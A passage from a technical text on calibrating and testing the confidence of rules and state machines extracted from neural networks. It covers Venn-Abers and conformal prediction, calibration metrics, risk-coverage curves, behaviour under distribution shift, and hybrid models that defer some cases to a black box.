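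For users who need a single number, Johansson and colleagues combine the interval's lower end p₀ and upper end p₁ into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.64 here, compared with a raw frequency of 1.

Pooling can hide gaps in the held-out data. Suppose a fourth leaf has a raw frequency of 80%, and no held-out input has reached it. Because its frequency lies between those of the two pooled leaves, it gets the same range of 0.62 to 0.67, though no query supports it, while the rule-by-rule formula gives it a range of 0 to 1.

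#### How well it worked

*Venn predictors for well-calibrated probability estimation trees* (Johansson, Löfström and colleagues, 2018) had already found that Venn prediction gave the most exact estimates for ordinary decision trees on every data set in its comparison. The 2022 study tested Venn-Abers prediction on extracted trees, using 25 two-class data sets with between 155 and 2,109 examples. Each result is an average over 100 splits into training and test data. The table shows a selection of the results.

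| Data set | Fidelity, uncalibrated | Average confidence minus fidelity | Fidelity, calibrated | Average confidence minus fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonar | 71.5% | +19.3 points | 73.3% | +1.0 points |
| liver | 77.2% | +12.7 | 79.3% | +0.5 |
| diabetes | 88.6% | +6.3 | 87.4% | +0.2 |
| kc1 | 93.5% | +3.8 | 93.1% | +0.4 |
| haberman | 98.1% | +0.8 | 98.3% | −1.2 |
| Mean of all 25 | 88.3% | +6.0 | 88.2% | −0.7 |

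Calibration removed nearly all the overconfidence, and holding back a third of the data barely reduced fidelity. When Johansson and colleagues sorted the predictions into five groups by confidence, the average gap between confidence and fidelity fell from 6.4 points to 1.8. They write that the gap grew on two data sets, but their results show that it grew on three, all of which had small gaps to begin with.

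They also report large improvements in two other measures, but those figures look wrong. They give an average squared error of 0.951 for the uncalibrated haberman tree, where 1 is the worst possible value. A tree that agrees with the network 98% of the time can't have an error that high, so they may have calculated it from the probability of the wrong class.

The Venn-Abers ranges averaged about four points wide, and for every data set the average range contained the actual fidelity. But an average over a whole data set can be right even when the ranges for individual leaves are wrong, so Johansson and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that a user would know exactly how well the tree approximates the network for every input.

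#### An example from drug discovery

Johansson and colleagues also trained a network on 12,665 molecules to predict which ones block CYP2C19, an enzyme that helps the body process drugs. The network was right 76.4% of the time and the extracted tree 71.8%. Three of the tree's leaves show what calibration adds:

- If LogP, a measure of how a molecule dissolves, is at most 1.2, the answer is "no inhibition", with a range of 0.961 to 1.
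- If LogP is above 4.1 and four conditions on the molecule's structure hold, the answer is "inhibition", with a range of 0.929 to 0.995.
- If LogP is above 2.5 and a measure of the molecule's carbon bonds lies between 0.47 and 0.56, the leaf is "indecisive", with a range of 0.451 to 0.656.

A chemist can use the first two rules to predict the network's output, but the third is little better than chance. Johansson and colleagues point out that the network may still work well on the molecules in the third leaf. The low numbers mean only that the tree found no simple pattern in the network's predictions for them.

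### Averages that hide ignorance

A model can satisfy a valid guarantee overall and still be nearly useless on some inputs. Suppose conformal sets contain the network's answer 94% of the time for a common kind of input, which makes up 95% of cases, and 14% of the time for the rest. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90, which meets a 90% guarantee, but the sets miss the network's answer on 86% of the rare inputs.

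*Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) gives a milder example from real measurements. It compares networks with fitted models that imitate their decisions, and certifies an input if the winning action's lead over the next best is large relative to the fitted model's error. If the lead is more than twice the error, the error can't change the winner, even if it lowers the winning score and raises the other. On one task, the fitted model and the network agreed on 99.2% of all inputs. They agreed on every certified input, but on only 82.6% of the uncertified inputs, which made up 4.5% of the total.

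#### Calibration by rule

The standard remedy is to calibrate each group of inputs separately, so that the guarantee holds within each group. For a decision tree, the natural groups are the leaves, and Boström notes in his lecture slides that this approach can guarantee the error level at each one. It also keeps the rules readable, because every input in a leaf gets the same set of answers. In one of his examples, a rule about molecules predicts "good or medium solubility".

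The disadvantage is that each group has less data. *Conformal Decision Rules* (Abdelqader, Smirnov and colleagues, 2022) gave every rule its own conformal predictor and tested the method on the haberman data and a collection of spam emails. It calibrated against true labels rather than a network's answers, but the statistics are the same. The error rates were valid, but a single predictor for all the data was usually more informative because it could use every calibration case. Separate predictors did better on some data, such as the spam emails.

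Calibrating a tree with 30 leaves on 99 cases per leaf takes almost 3,000 queries to the network. Rare leaves are the main difficulty, because if one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, collecting 99 cases takes about 100,000 inputs. But only those 99 need to go to the network, since the tree determines which leaf an input reaches. Calibration by leaf is therefore practical when inputs are plentiful and only queries are limited.

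When inputs are scarce, one can group rules by support, for example by pooling all rules with fewer than ten recorded observations. The group's threshold would then reflect how well rules with little support perform on average. The user has to define the groups before looking at the calibration results, because choosing them afterwards would reintroduce the bias that the held-out data were meant to remove.

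The guarantee for a group is still an average within that group. If a leaf approves every applicant with an income above $50,000, calibration on typical applicants would be little evidence that the leaf's confidence is right for an applicant who earns $2 million.

### When the inputs change

Calibration can also fail when the mix of inputs changes. If the rare inputs in the example above grow from 5% to 50% of all cases, the rate drops from 90% to 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 54%.

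Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues described a correction in 2019. Each calibration case i gets a weight wᵢ, which is the frequency of such inputs in the new source divided by their frequency in the old one. The threshold for a 90% target is then the smallest score t for which the cases with scores up to t have enough weight:

Σ wᵢ (over cases with sᵢ ≤ t) ≥ 0.9 · (Σ wᵢ (over all cases) + w_new)

Here sᵢ is the score of case i and w_new is the weight of the new input. If all the weights are equal, this gives the 90th smallest of 99 scores, as before.

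In the example, common inputs have a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and rare ones a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. If five of the 99 calibration cases are rare, they account for half the total weight, and the threshold for a new rare input is the highest or second-highest of the 99 scores. If only three were rare, there would be too few for a 90% guarantee, so no threshold would satisfy the formula for a new rare input and the set would have to include every answer.

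Reweighting assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed and the answer for each input is the same as before. This assumption is safer when confidence estimates whether the rules match the network than when it estimates whether they match the real outcome. House prices may rise after the calibration, but the network will give the same output for the same house unless someone retrains it.

The assumption is less safe for an extracted state machine, because weights based on state elements and inputs don't reflect any change in the mix of internal states within a region. Long runs of 1s could cause such a change in A.

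If the system is still available, querying it again on inputs from the new source is simpler than reweighting. Reweighting is mainly useful when querying again is impossible or too expensive, but there are enough of the new inputs to estimate the weights.

### Dead transitions

Reweighting can't help with inputs that are missing from the calibration data, because there are no cases to weight. For example, held-out sequences from the original source will almost never reach the dead transition at C on 1, so calibration by rule gives a range of 0 to 1 and a set with every possible answer. This result is correct but adds no information beyond the empty row in the transition table.

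Pooled conformal prediction can do worse. If the machine is in C and receives a 1, every output has a probability of zero and therefore a score of 1. Any threshold below 1 then gives an empty prediction set, which counts as an error. The overall guarantee allows such errors. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, about 9.5% of steps use this transition, so a machine could achieve 90% coverage per step and still fail every time it receives a 1 in C.

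A program should therefore ignore the threshold at dead transitions and return every possible answer. This can't break the guarantee, because adding answers to a set can't remove the correct one. Narrowing the set requires new queries at the transition from C on 1. Using the same observations both to write the missing rule and to calibrate it would make the rule overconfident.

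## Testing whether the confidence can be trusted

Calibration fits a model's confidence to one sample of the system's answers. Finding out whether it worked takes a second sample, which neither the extractor nor the calibration program has used. A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the conditions of use: the source of the inputs, the length of the sequences, the system's starting state, and the results that would count as a pass.
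2. Draw fresh inputs from that source, or whole fresh sequences if the system has an internal state.
3. Run the model and store each prediction with its confidence and any warning. Then run the system on the same inputs and note where the two agree.
4. Score the confidence.
5. Change the conditions and repeat.

A pass mark is only useful if it is set before the results are known. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) set such marks for models that imitate simulations of hot plasma, much like Jacobsson's fusion example. One prediction was that the models' 90% error bars would contain fewer than 85% of the simulation's results for plasmas of an unfamiliar shape. They contained 85.3%, so the paper lists the prediction as not met.

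The test must also run the model as it will be used. If a program uses the network's internal vector to reset an extracted machine to the correct state element after every step, an error affects only one prediction. A machine that replaces the network gets no such correction, so one wrong transition can make the rest of its predictions wrong.

Fresh sequences can duplicate earlier ones exactly, especially in the A, B, C example, where sequences average fewer than three transitions. An estimate of performance in use should include these duplicates, but it helps to report the score separately for sequences that aren't duplicates.

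Jacobsson suggests turning the errors that a test finds into a "grammar of mistakes". He would run the extracted machine on the network's task, record how often it errs at each transition, replace its outputs with these error rates, and merge state elements that have become equivalent. A program can do the same for the machine's disagreements with the network.

### Calibration and discrimination

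Suppose the A, B, C machine predicts the network's next output 1,000 times, on inputs from the original source. In 300 cases it is in A and receives a 1. It predicts "-" each time, and the network agrees 240 times. The network agrees with all of the other 700 predictions. Now compare three ways to attach confidence to these same predictions:

- *Flat* confidence is 0.94 for every prediction, the machine's average fidelity.
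- *Rule-based* confidence is 0.8 for A on 1 and 1 for everything else.
- *Timid* confidence is half the rule-based value, so 0.4 and 0.5.

A *reliability diagram* groups predictions by confidence and plots each group as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its predictions that agreed on the vertical axis. Calibrated groups lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. Flat confidence gives one point on the diagonal, rule-based confidence gives two points on it, and timid confidence gives two points far above it.

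The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, a_b is the share of those predictions that agreed, and c_b is the average confidence across the group. For timid confidence, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.47.

Two other scores can be computed without grouping the predictions. Both use the confidence of each prediction, c, and a value y that is 1 if the system agreed with the prediction and 0 if it didn't. The *Brier score* is the average of (c − y)² over all predictions. The *log loss* is the average of a penalty that equals −ln c when the system agreed and −ln(1 − c) when it didn't. Lower is better for both. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and a single disagreement at a confidence of 1 makes it infinite.

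| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Errors among the most confident 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.056 | 0.227 | 6% |
| Rule-based | 0 | 0.048 | 0.150 | 0% |
| Timid | 0.47 | 0.271 | 0.736 | 0% |

A test has to measure calibration separately from *discrimination*, the ability to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones. If a model gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which predictions to trust. A model can also rank its predictions correctly while its confidence is far too low.

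The Brier score mixes the two, but Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take it apart:

Brier = Σ (n_b/n)(c_b − a_b)² − Σ (n_b/n)(a_b − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term penalizes poor calibration, and the second rewards groups whose agreement rate differs from the overall rate a. The third depends only on how often the model agrees with the system. Rule-based confidence gets a reward of 0.0084, which is its entire advantage over flat confidence. Timid confidence gets the same reward but also a penalty of 0.223.

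#### Error rate against share answered

The *risk-coverage curve* measures discrimination directly. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) computes it by keeping the most confident share of the predictions, measuring the error rate among them, and repeating this for every share. With rule-based confidence, the model makes no errors until it answers more than 70% of cases, and then the error rate climbs to 6%. With flat confidence, all predictions tie, so the model drops cases in arbitrary order and the expected error rate is 6% at every share. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this horizontal line as the baseline a confidence score has to beat.

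Ties are common in extracted models because every case under a rule gets the same confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that a widely used program treats tied cases as separate steps, which adds random noise to the curve. Computing the error rate only where the confidence value changes avoids this. For rule-based confidence, that leaves two points, at 70% and 100%.

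People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 0.06 for flat confidence and about 0.01 for rule-based confidence. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues against averaging error rates over all shares, as this area does. Subtracting the area of an ideal ordering still doesn't isolate how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because the result depends on overall accuracy. Reporting the largest share of cases the model can answer within a chosen error limit is more practical. With a limit of 1%, that share is 70% for rule-based confidence and zero for flat confidence.

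A scoring rule that allows abstention tests whether the confidence leads to good decisions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention, where t is a stated threshold. A model with calibrated confidence does best by answering whenever its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points, and the machine answers everything and averages 0.76 with either flat or rule-based confidence. At t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points. The machine still answers everything with flat confidence and averages 0.40, but with rule-based confidence it abstains on the 300 doubtful cases and averages 0.70. With timid confidence, it always abstains at both thresholds and scores 0.

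#### Choosing the groups

The ECE depends on how one groups the predictions. Small groups make it too high. If predictions are right exactly 90% of the time, the observed rate in a group of 20 will still be off by about five points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.05. Large groups can make it too low because opposite errors cancel. If two equally common rules both have a confidence of 0.9, and one always agrees with the system while the other agrees 80% of the time, grouping them together hides both errors.

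*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of groups grows with the sample size. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived an optimal number for groups of equal width and for groups of equal size. *V-ECE* (2026) instead uses a separately fitted function to correct the confidences. Its estimate of one version of the calibration error is unbiased as long as the function moves each confidence in the right direction, even if by the wrong amount.

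With an extracted model, a simpler choice is to treat each rule as its own group. This keeps errors in different rules from cancelling out, but rare rules will have too few test cases to judge.

### Scoring a prediction with a gap

After three 1s from A, the original A, B, C machine gives "-" a probability of 0.512 and "+" a probability of 0.128. The remaining 0.36 is lost at the dead transition at C on 1. If we score these probabilities without adjusting them, the log loss is 0.67 if the output is "-" and 2.06 if it is "+". Adding half of the missing probability to each output lowers these losses to 0.37 and 1.18, so the score improves whichever output occurs, even though the adjustment adds no information to the machine.

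The problem also arises with scores other than log loss. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) cites a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, which covers a broad class of scores that includes the Brier score. The theorem shows that for any forecast that breaks the laws of probability, some consistent forecast scores better in every possible outcome.

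The leak can also be read as a range, from 0.51 to 0.87 for "-", but no score can reward forecasters for reporting such a range truthfully. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that any score under which forecasters never gain by misreporting their range must give every forecast the same score.

The tester therefore has to choose a convention. One is to spread the missing probability evenly over the outputs. Another is to count it as partial abstention at a stated cost k:

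score = (1 − m) · L + m · k

Here m is the missing probability and L is the log loss of the remaining probabilities after dividing them by their sum.

The choice can decide which model wins. Take as a rival the machine that fills the gap with the average for input 1 and so gives "-" a probability of 0.81. Suppose that in 100 test sequences the network's output after three 1s is "-" 70 times and "+" 30 times. Lower scores are better:

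| Treatment of the missing probability | Machine with the gap | Machine with the guess | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.61 | 0.65 | Gap |
| Abstention at a cost of 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | Gap |
| Abstention at a cost of 1 | 0.77 | 0.65 | Guess |

The machine with the gap scores better than one that spreads the probability evenly only when the penalty for abstaining is below 0.66. This threshold is slightly lower than the log loss of a coin flip between two outputs, which is 0.69. At a penalty of 0.69, the machine with the gap scores 0.66 and narrowly loses. Spreading mixes the coin flip with the rest of the prediction before taking the logarithm, which gives a lower loss than scoring the two parts separately.

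The right way to score abstentions depends on what the user does when the model abstains, so no calculation can determine it. The tester should choose the penalty for abstaining before the test and, if the result is close, report the penalty at which the winner changes.

### How many predictions are enough

Suppose a model makes 300 independent predictions with a confidence of 0.95, and the system agrees with 270 of them. The observed rate is 0.90. If the claim were true, the standard error of the observed rate would be

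√(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) = 0.0126

The shortfall of 0.05 is about four times as large. A correct claim would produce a result at least this bad only about once in 3,500 tests, so the model is overconfident. With 27 agreements out of 30, the observed rate would be the same, but a correct claim would produce a result at least that bad in 19% of tests.

To detect a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a test needs about 150 independent predictions. Detecting a drop to 0.94 takes about 3,100. Testing each rule separately requires that many predictions per rule.

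#### Steps of one sequence

The calculation fails if the 300 predictions are 30 steps from each of 10 sequences. When an extracted machine makes a wrong move, it enters the wrong state element and may keep making errors. In the extreme case, all 30 disagreements come from one sequence in which the machine went wrong at the first step. That amounts to one failure in 10 sequences, which is weak evidence against a claimed confidence of 95%.

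*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that allows for such groups:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the usual standard error from the observed rate, sᵢ is 1 for an agreement and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different steps within the same sequence. In the extreme case, the standard error rises from 0.017 to 0.095, the same as 10 independent observations would give. In that case, the shortfall is only half a standard error.

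Most cases are less extreme. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from survey research that divides the sample size by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 30 steps per sequence and a correlation of 0.2 within sequences, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 steps count as about 44 independent predictions. The shortfall is then 1.5 standard errors, which is no longer convincing.

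*GYROval* also cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the corrected standard errors tend to be too small. Adding sequences therefore helps more than lengthening them. A tester who estimates the error by resampling should resample whole sequences. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, does the same with groups of related questions.

Ignoring such groups can also spoil the calibration being tested. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used repeated measurements of aircraft engines to predict how long each engine would last. When they split the data at random by measurement, the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data. The resulting conformal intervals were 10% to 30% narrower than with a split by whole engines, and for new engines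 they contained the true value 2 to 6 percentage points less often.

### Withholding a region on purpose

A direct test of ignorance warnings is to withhold the data from a chosen region and check whether the model produces warnings there. The tester removes all sequences that enter the region, then extracts the model again from the remaining data. Deleting a rule from a finished machine isn't enough, because the region's data would already have shaped the machine's state elements. The tester must also set any warning thresholds without using the withheld sequences.

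The new model then runs on fresh cases, some from the withheld region and some from familiar ones. The detection rate is the share of withheld cases that trigger a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that do. Neither rate is informative alone, since a model that always warns has a perfect detection rate.

For the A, B, C machine, one could withhold every sequence in which the network receives a 1 in B. A program that warns about missing pairs should then warn when it receives a 1 in B. If it doesn't, a merge may have filled the gap with a rule from another state element, as in the example where C got a rule from D.

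A harder version of the test withholds all sequences with three 1s in a row. Only the combination of steps in these sequences is new, so a check for missing pairs can't detect them. Withholding several regions in turn makes sense because even a thousand cases from one region are only one example of an unfamiliar region.

The share of warnings that are right also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Suppose the detection rate is 90%, the false alarm rate is 1%, and one case in a hundred is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 cases, 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 99 of the 9,900 familiar ones trigger a warning, so fewer than half the warnings are right.

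#### Unfamiliar or wrong

Vakhshouri ran a test of this kind on about 39,000 simulated plasmas, using models that predict how fast an instability at the plasma's edge will grow. Vakhshouri trained the models on plasmas whose cross-section had low triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped it is, and tested them on plasmas with higher triangularity. One alarm measured how much five networks disagreed, and the other measured how far the input was from the training data. Each had a false alarm rate of about 1%.

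Disagreement flagged only 2% of the unfamiliar plasmas, and distance flagged 22%. Both did poorly by the standard of the withheld-region test. But a warning was unnecessary for most of them, since the error bars still contained the simulation's result in 85.3% of cases.

Vakhshouri therefore also checked whether the alarms flagged the cases where the error bars failed. Of the cases that disagreement flagged, 92% were such failures, but they made up only about one in eight of all failures. Sending every case flagged by either alarm to the simulation removed 22.7% of the unfamiliar cases and raised the success rate on the rest to 92.5%. By these figures, the two alarms together caught about 60% of the failures, but most of the cases they flagged were not failures. Vakhshouri had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation on other data.

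A second experiment shows why false alarms matter. A model trained almost entirely on one plasma configuration received data from six real ones, three of which had also been used to fine-tune it. The disagreement alarm flagged only the three new ones. The distance alarm flagged all six, so it was useless there despite a detection rate of 100%. Vakhshouri notes that six cases are a demonstration and can't establish a rate.

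### Confidence under changed inputs

The last step of the procedure is to change the conditions. Lawal and colleagues' comparison is the most systematic recent example. They tested 12 methods that produce 95% intervals on seven engineering data sets, at three levels of change. The first was an ordinary random split. In the second, the new cases were skewed towards one end of a physical variable's range but overlapped with the training data. In the third, most of the new cases lay entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training data.

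On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every data set. At the second level, average coverage fell only a little, but for most methods, coverage in the worst group of cases was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. At the third level, the 11 methods that always give an interval covered 40% to 75% of the true values on average, and no method was reliably better than the others.

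Decision trees failed especially clearly, which matters because many extractors produce them. In a data set on heating, two tree-based methods predicted an average load of 22.8 for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. Even after calibration on the familiar range, the tree-based intervals contained the true value in only 2% to 4% of these cases and in none of those in a data set on the drag of yachts at high speed.

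The twelfth method, reweighted conformal prediction, can also abstain. At the third level, it abstained on 85% of cases on average. It covered close to 95% of the cases it answered, except on concrete, where it answered 3% of cases and covered only 67% of those.

These experiments mostly compare predictions with physical measurements. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues came closer to rule extraction in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), where they measured agreement between networks and simplified versions of them. They trained small language models on nested brackets of 20 types, up to 10 levels deep. They simplified the part of each model that matches closing brackets to opening ones, either by replacing internal vectors with the nearest of a few cluster averages or by keeping only a few dimensions.

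Simplified models with only four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the originals remained almost perfect, but the simplified models deviated considerably from them. Another simplification made the network attend to a single earlier bracket. It was faithful to the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, which is also a failure of fidelity.

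The loss of agreement was uneven in larger models that complete computer code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java, the language of the training data, and to as little as 61% for other languages. But deeper nesting in Java had no visible effect. Friedman and colleagues did not test confidence estimates, though any confidence calibrated on the familiar bracket patterns would have been too high on the new ones.

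Recalibration on familiar data does little to improve calibration under such changes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a correction fitted to an image classifier's results on clear satellite images left its calibration error under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe changes, recalibrated image classifiers could be worse calibrated than the same classifiers without correction.

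Recalibrating with a few results from the new conditions is more useful. When Vakhshouri did this with 30 simulations of the new plasma shape, the error bars again contained 90.3% of the results on average, but 82% or less in the worst 5% of samples.

### How a test can mislead

A model can achieve excellent coverage by making very broad predictions. One method that Lawal and colleagues tested covered every case in a data set on ship engines, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of possible values. An extracted machine can also cover every case by listing every output as possible. Results should therefore include the size of the intervals or prediction sets and the share of cases in which the model abstained.

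The definition of an abstention can change a test's result. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, two scores for the same language model differed by 0.309, and 0.273 of that gap came from differences in how abstentions were identified. For an extracted model, the tester has to decide in advance whether a set containing every possible output counts as a correct answer or an abstention.

Error bars can be about right on average but too wide for some cases and too narrow for others. Vakhshouri's were meant to contain 90% of the results and came close to that overall, but they contained about 95% for stable and nearly stable plasmas and only 78.4% for the most unstable ones. Calibrating separately for different ranges of the predicted growth rate raised the 78.4% to 88.4%.

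Combining results from several models can distort the risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* used five models, each with its own calibration, so a confidence of 0.9 from one didn't mean quite the same thing as 0.9 from another. The area under the combined curve can therefore differ considerably from the average of the five models' areas. The same applies to machines extracted from different samples of the recorded data.

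Choosing settings by their test results inflates those results. Lawal and colleagues avoided this by tuning every method on training data alone. They found that settings that did better in validation also tended to do better in testing on random splits and under mild changes. Under severe changes, validation gave practically no guidance, since the correlation between improvement in validation and improvement in testing was only 0.04.

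Programming errors can look like findings too. An early summary of Vakhshouri's work reported a correlation of 0.69 between the disagreement among the networks and their actual error, but the program had computed this figure before one of the networks finished training. After they had all finished, the correlation on familiar plasmas was about zero.

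## Predicting the system with a model that may abstain

Whether to rely on a prediction depends on its confidence, the cost of an error and the cost of the fallback. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 20 and running the underlying system costs 1. A prediction with confidence p then has an expected cost of 20 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 only if p is above 0.95. If an error costs L and the fallback costs F, the rule is:

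answer if p > 1 − F/L, otherwise run the system

C. K. Chow analyzed this rule in 1970 for machines that read characters and could reject the ones they couldn't identify reliably. If the confidences are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejected cases. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the confidences alone. The expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − p over the answers given, where p is the confidence in each answer, so ten answers with a confidence of 0.97 add 0.3 expected errors. With calibrated confidence, a user can estimate the number of errors at any threshold from a batch of inputs without running the system on them.

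For single predictions on inputs from the original source, running the network every time gives a loss of 1 per prediction. Using the A, B, C machine every time gives an average loss of 1.20, because 6% of its predictions are wrong. If the machine answers only when a rule's 95% lower bound is above 0.95, it abstains at A on 1 and at C on 0. The network then runs only on these steps, which are 30% of the total, so the average loss falls to 0.30. If the other three rules were no more reliable than their lower bounds, the average loss would be 0.48. A machine with the same confidence of 0.94 in every prediction would always abstain, so the loss would stay at 1.

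Some errors are worse than others. Suppose "+" is an alarm, and we assign a loss of 20 to a missed alarm, 2 to a false alarm, and 1 to running the network. At A on 1, the network outputs "-" four times out of five, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 for predicting "-" and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for predicting "+". Running the network is therefore the best choice. If running it had a loss of 2, the best choice would be to predict "+", even though "-" is the more likely output.

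A range of probabilities settles whether to fall back only if the threshold lies outside it. After three 1s, the machine's range for "-" is 0.51 to 0.87, and falling back is right throughout that range. At C on 0, the imprecise Dirichlet interval is 0.33 to 1, which contains the threshold. Using the lower end is safer there, and the fallback adds an observation where the machine has only one.

### Rules for some cases, the original model for the rest

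Wang (2018), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, built classifiers that divide the work in this way. Each has a few rules for "yes", a few rules for "no", and a black-box model for every input that no rule covers. The training program looks for the rules that minimize

error rate + θ₁ · (number of rules) − θ₂ · (share of cases the rules answer)

Here θ₂ corresponds to F/L. If an error is 20 times as bad as running the black box, θ₂ is 0.05. Ignoring θ₁, a rule that answers another 10% of cases is then worth adding if it raises the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

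Wang looked for the largest share of cases that rules could handle in place of a black box without reducing overall accuracy. The black box was a recurrent network for the Yelp reviews and one of three kinds of tree ensemble for the other data. No hybrid of rules and black box needed more than five rules.

| Task | Accuracy of the black boxes | Share answered by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 82% | 89% to 91% |
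| Juvenile delinquency | 90% to 91% | 61% to 82% |
| Criminal reoffending | 69% to 74% | 65% to 82% |
| Hospital readmission | 64% | 10% to 26% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 76% | 43% |

A single rule handled 78% of cases in the delinquency data. It predicts no delinquency if no family member or friend has ever attacked the child with a weapon, and the child's friends have not hit or threatened people without reason or broken in somewhere to steal. The shares in the table may be somewhat too high, because Wang seems to have picked the best hybrids by their test results.

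When the rules do reduce accuracy, the same arithmetic shows whether the exchange is worthwhile. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, used two rules to answer 71.6% of cases in a census data set, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The hybrid was right 85.0% of the time, and the black box alone 85.6%. Out of 1,000 cases, the rules save 716 runs of the black box and add six errors, or about 120 runs saved per added error. If one error counts as much as 20 runs, the exchange is well worthwhile.

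Wang's hybrid for medical crowdfunding does worse. A neural network predicted with 96% accuracy whether a campaign would fail, using data from its first week. Rules that used only what was known at launch answered 82% of cases and left the rest to the network, but this hybrid was only 77% accurate. It avoids only about four runs of the network for each error it adds. If the network was as accurate on the remaining cases as on average, the rules were right only 73% of the time. But they give an answer a week earlier, which may matter to a patient who needs to find other funding.

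Rules can sometimes handle most of the cases without reducing accuracy. On the delinquency data, Wang and Lin found that accuracy stayed level, and even rose slightly, until the rules handled 80% of cases, and then dropped quickly. On two other tasks, predicting whether drivers accept a coupon and whether the police frisk someone they have stopped, accuracy fell with every increase in the rules' share.

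#### The wrong target for prediction

These accuracies measure how often the hybrids match the true labels, not how often they match the black box. On the delinquency data, one of Wang and Lin's hybrids was right 90.6% of the time and its black box 90.4%. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) treats the simple component as a form of regularization and attributes such small gains to reduced overfitting. For someone who wants to predict the black box, each case where the hybrid corrects the black box's mistake counts as an error.

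The remedy is to train the rules on the black box's answers instead of the true labels. The fallback then makes no errors, and the program counts every disagreement with it as an error by the rules.

When the goal is to predict the true outcome, the fallback model can also be wrong. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) train decision trees in which each leaf either predicts or defers to another model. Each error adds a penalty of 1, and each deferral adds η. Leaving aside a separate penalty for extra leaves, deferring lowers the total penalty only if the other model's error rate on the cases in that leaf, plus η, is below the leaf's own error rate. With η = 0.05 and a black box that errs on 10% of those cases, the leaf should predict unless its own error rate is above 15%.

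The comparison can go wrong if it uses the black box's training data. The black box looks best where it has overfitted, so the tree tends to defer there. Heile and colleagues found that the black box's test error on deferred cases can be more than ten times the tree's error on the cases it keeps, though deferred cases are presumably also harder. They retrain the black box with full weight on the deferred cases and less weight on cases further away. Retraining isn't an option when the aim is to predict a fixed system.

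Their other idea carries over more easily. Cases that the first tree defers go to a second small tree, and only those that the second tree also defers reach the black box. In an example with bicycle data, the two trees have 13 leaves in total. A chain of extracted models could work the same way, with a small tree deferring cases to a larger one, and the larger one deferring to the network.

A model may also abstain more often for some people than for others. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) tested four hybrid methods on three data sets and found substantial differences in how often demographic groups received an answer from the rules. For some of the methods, setting a limit on these differences reduced them considerably with little loss of accuracy.

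### Confidence over many steps

A machine that replaces a recurrent network accumulates uncertainty with every step. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all steps so far have been right drops below 0.95 at the sixth step. With a probability of 0.999 per step, it stays above 0.95 for 51 steps. The chance of a correct output can be higher, since a machine in the wrong state element may still produce the right output by luck.

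Multiplying the probabilities can be badly wrong if the steps depend on each other. The A, B, C machine's total of 0.13 after ten 1s (0.8⁹), for example, assumes that a fifth of the probability in A moves to C at every 1. Two quite different networks could have produced the same counts of 240 and 60:

- In the *sorted* network, A contains internal states that always stay on a 1 and others that leave at once. The first 1 separates them, the second leads the ones that left into the missing transition, and no further losses follow.
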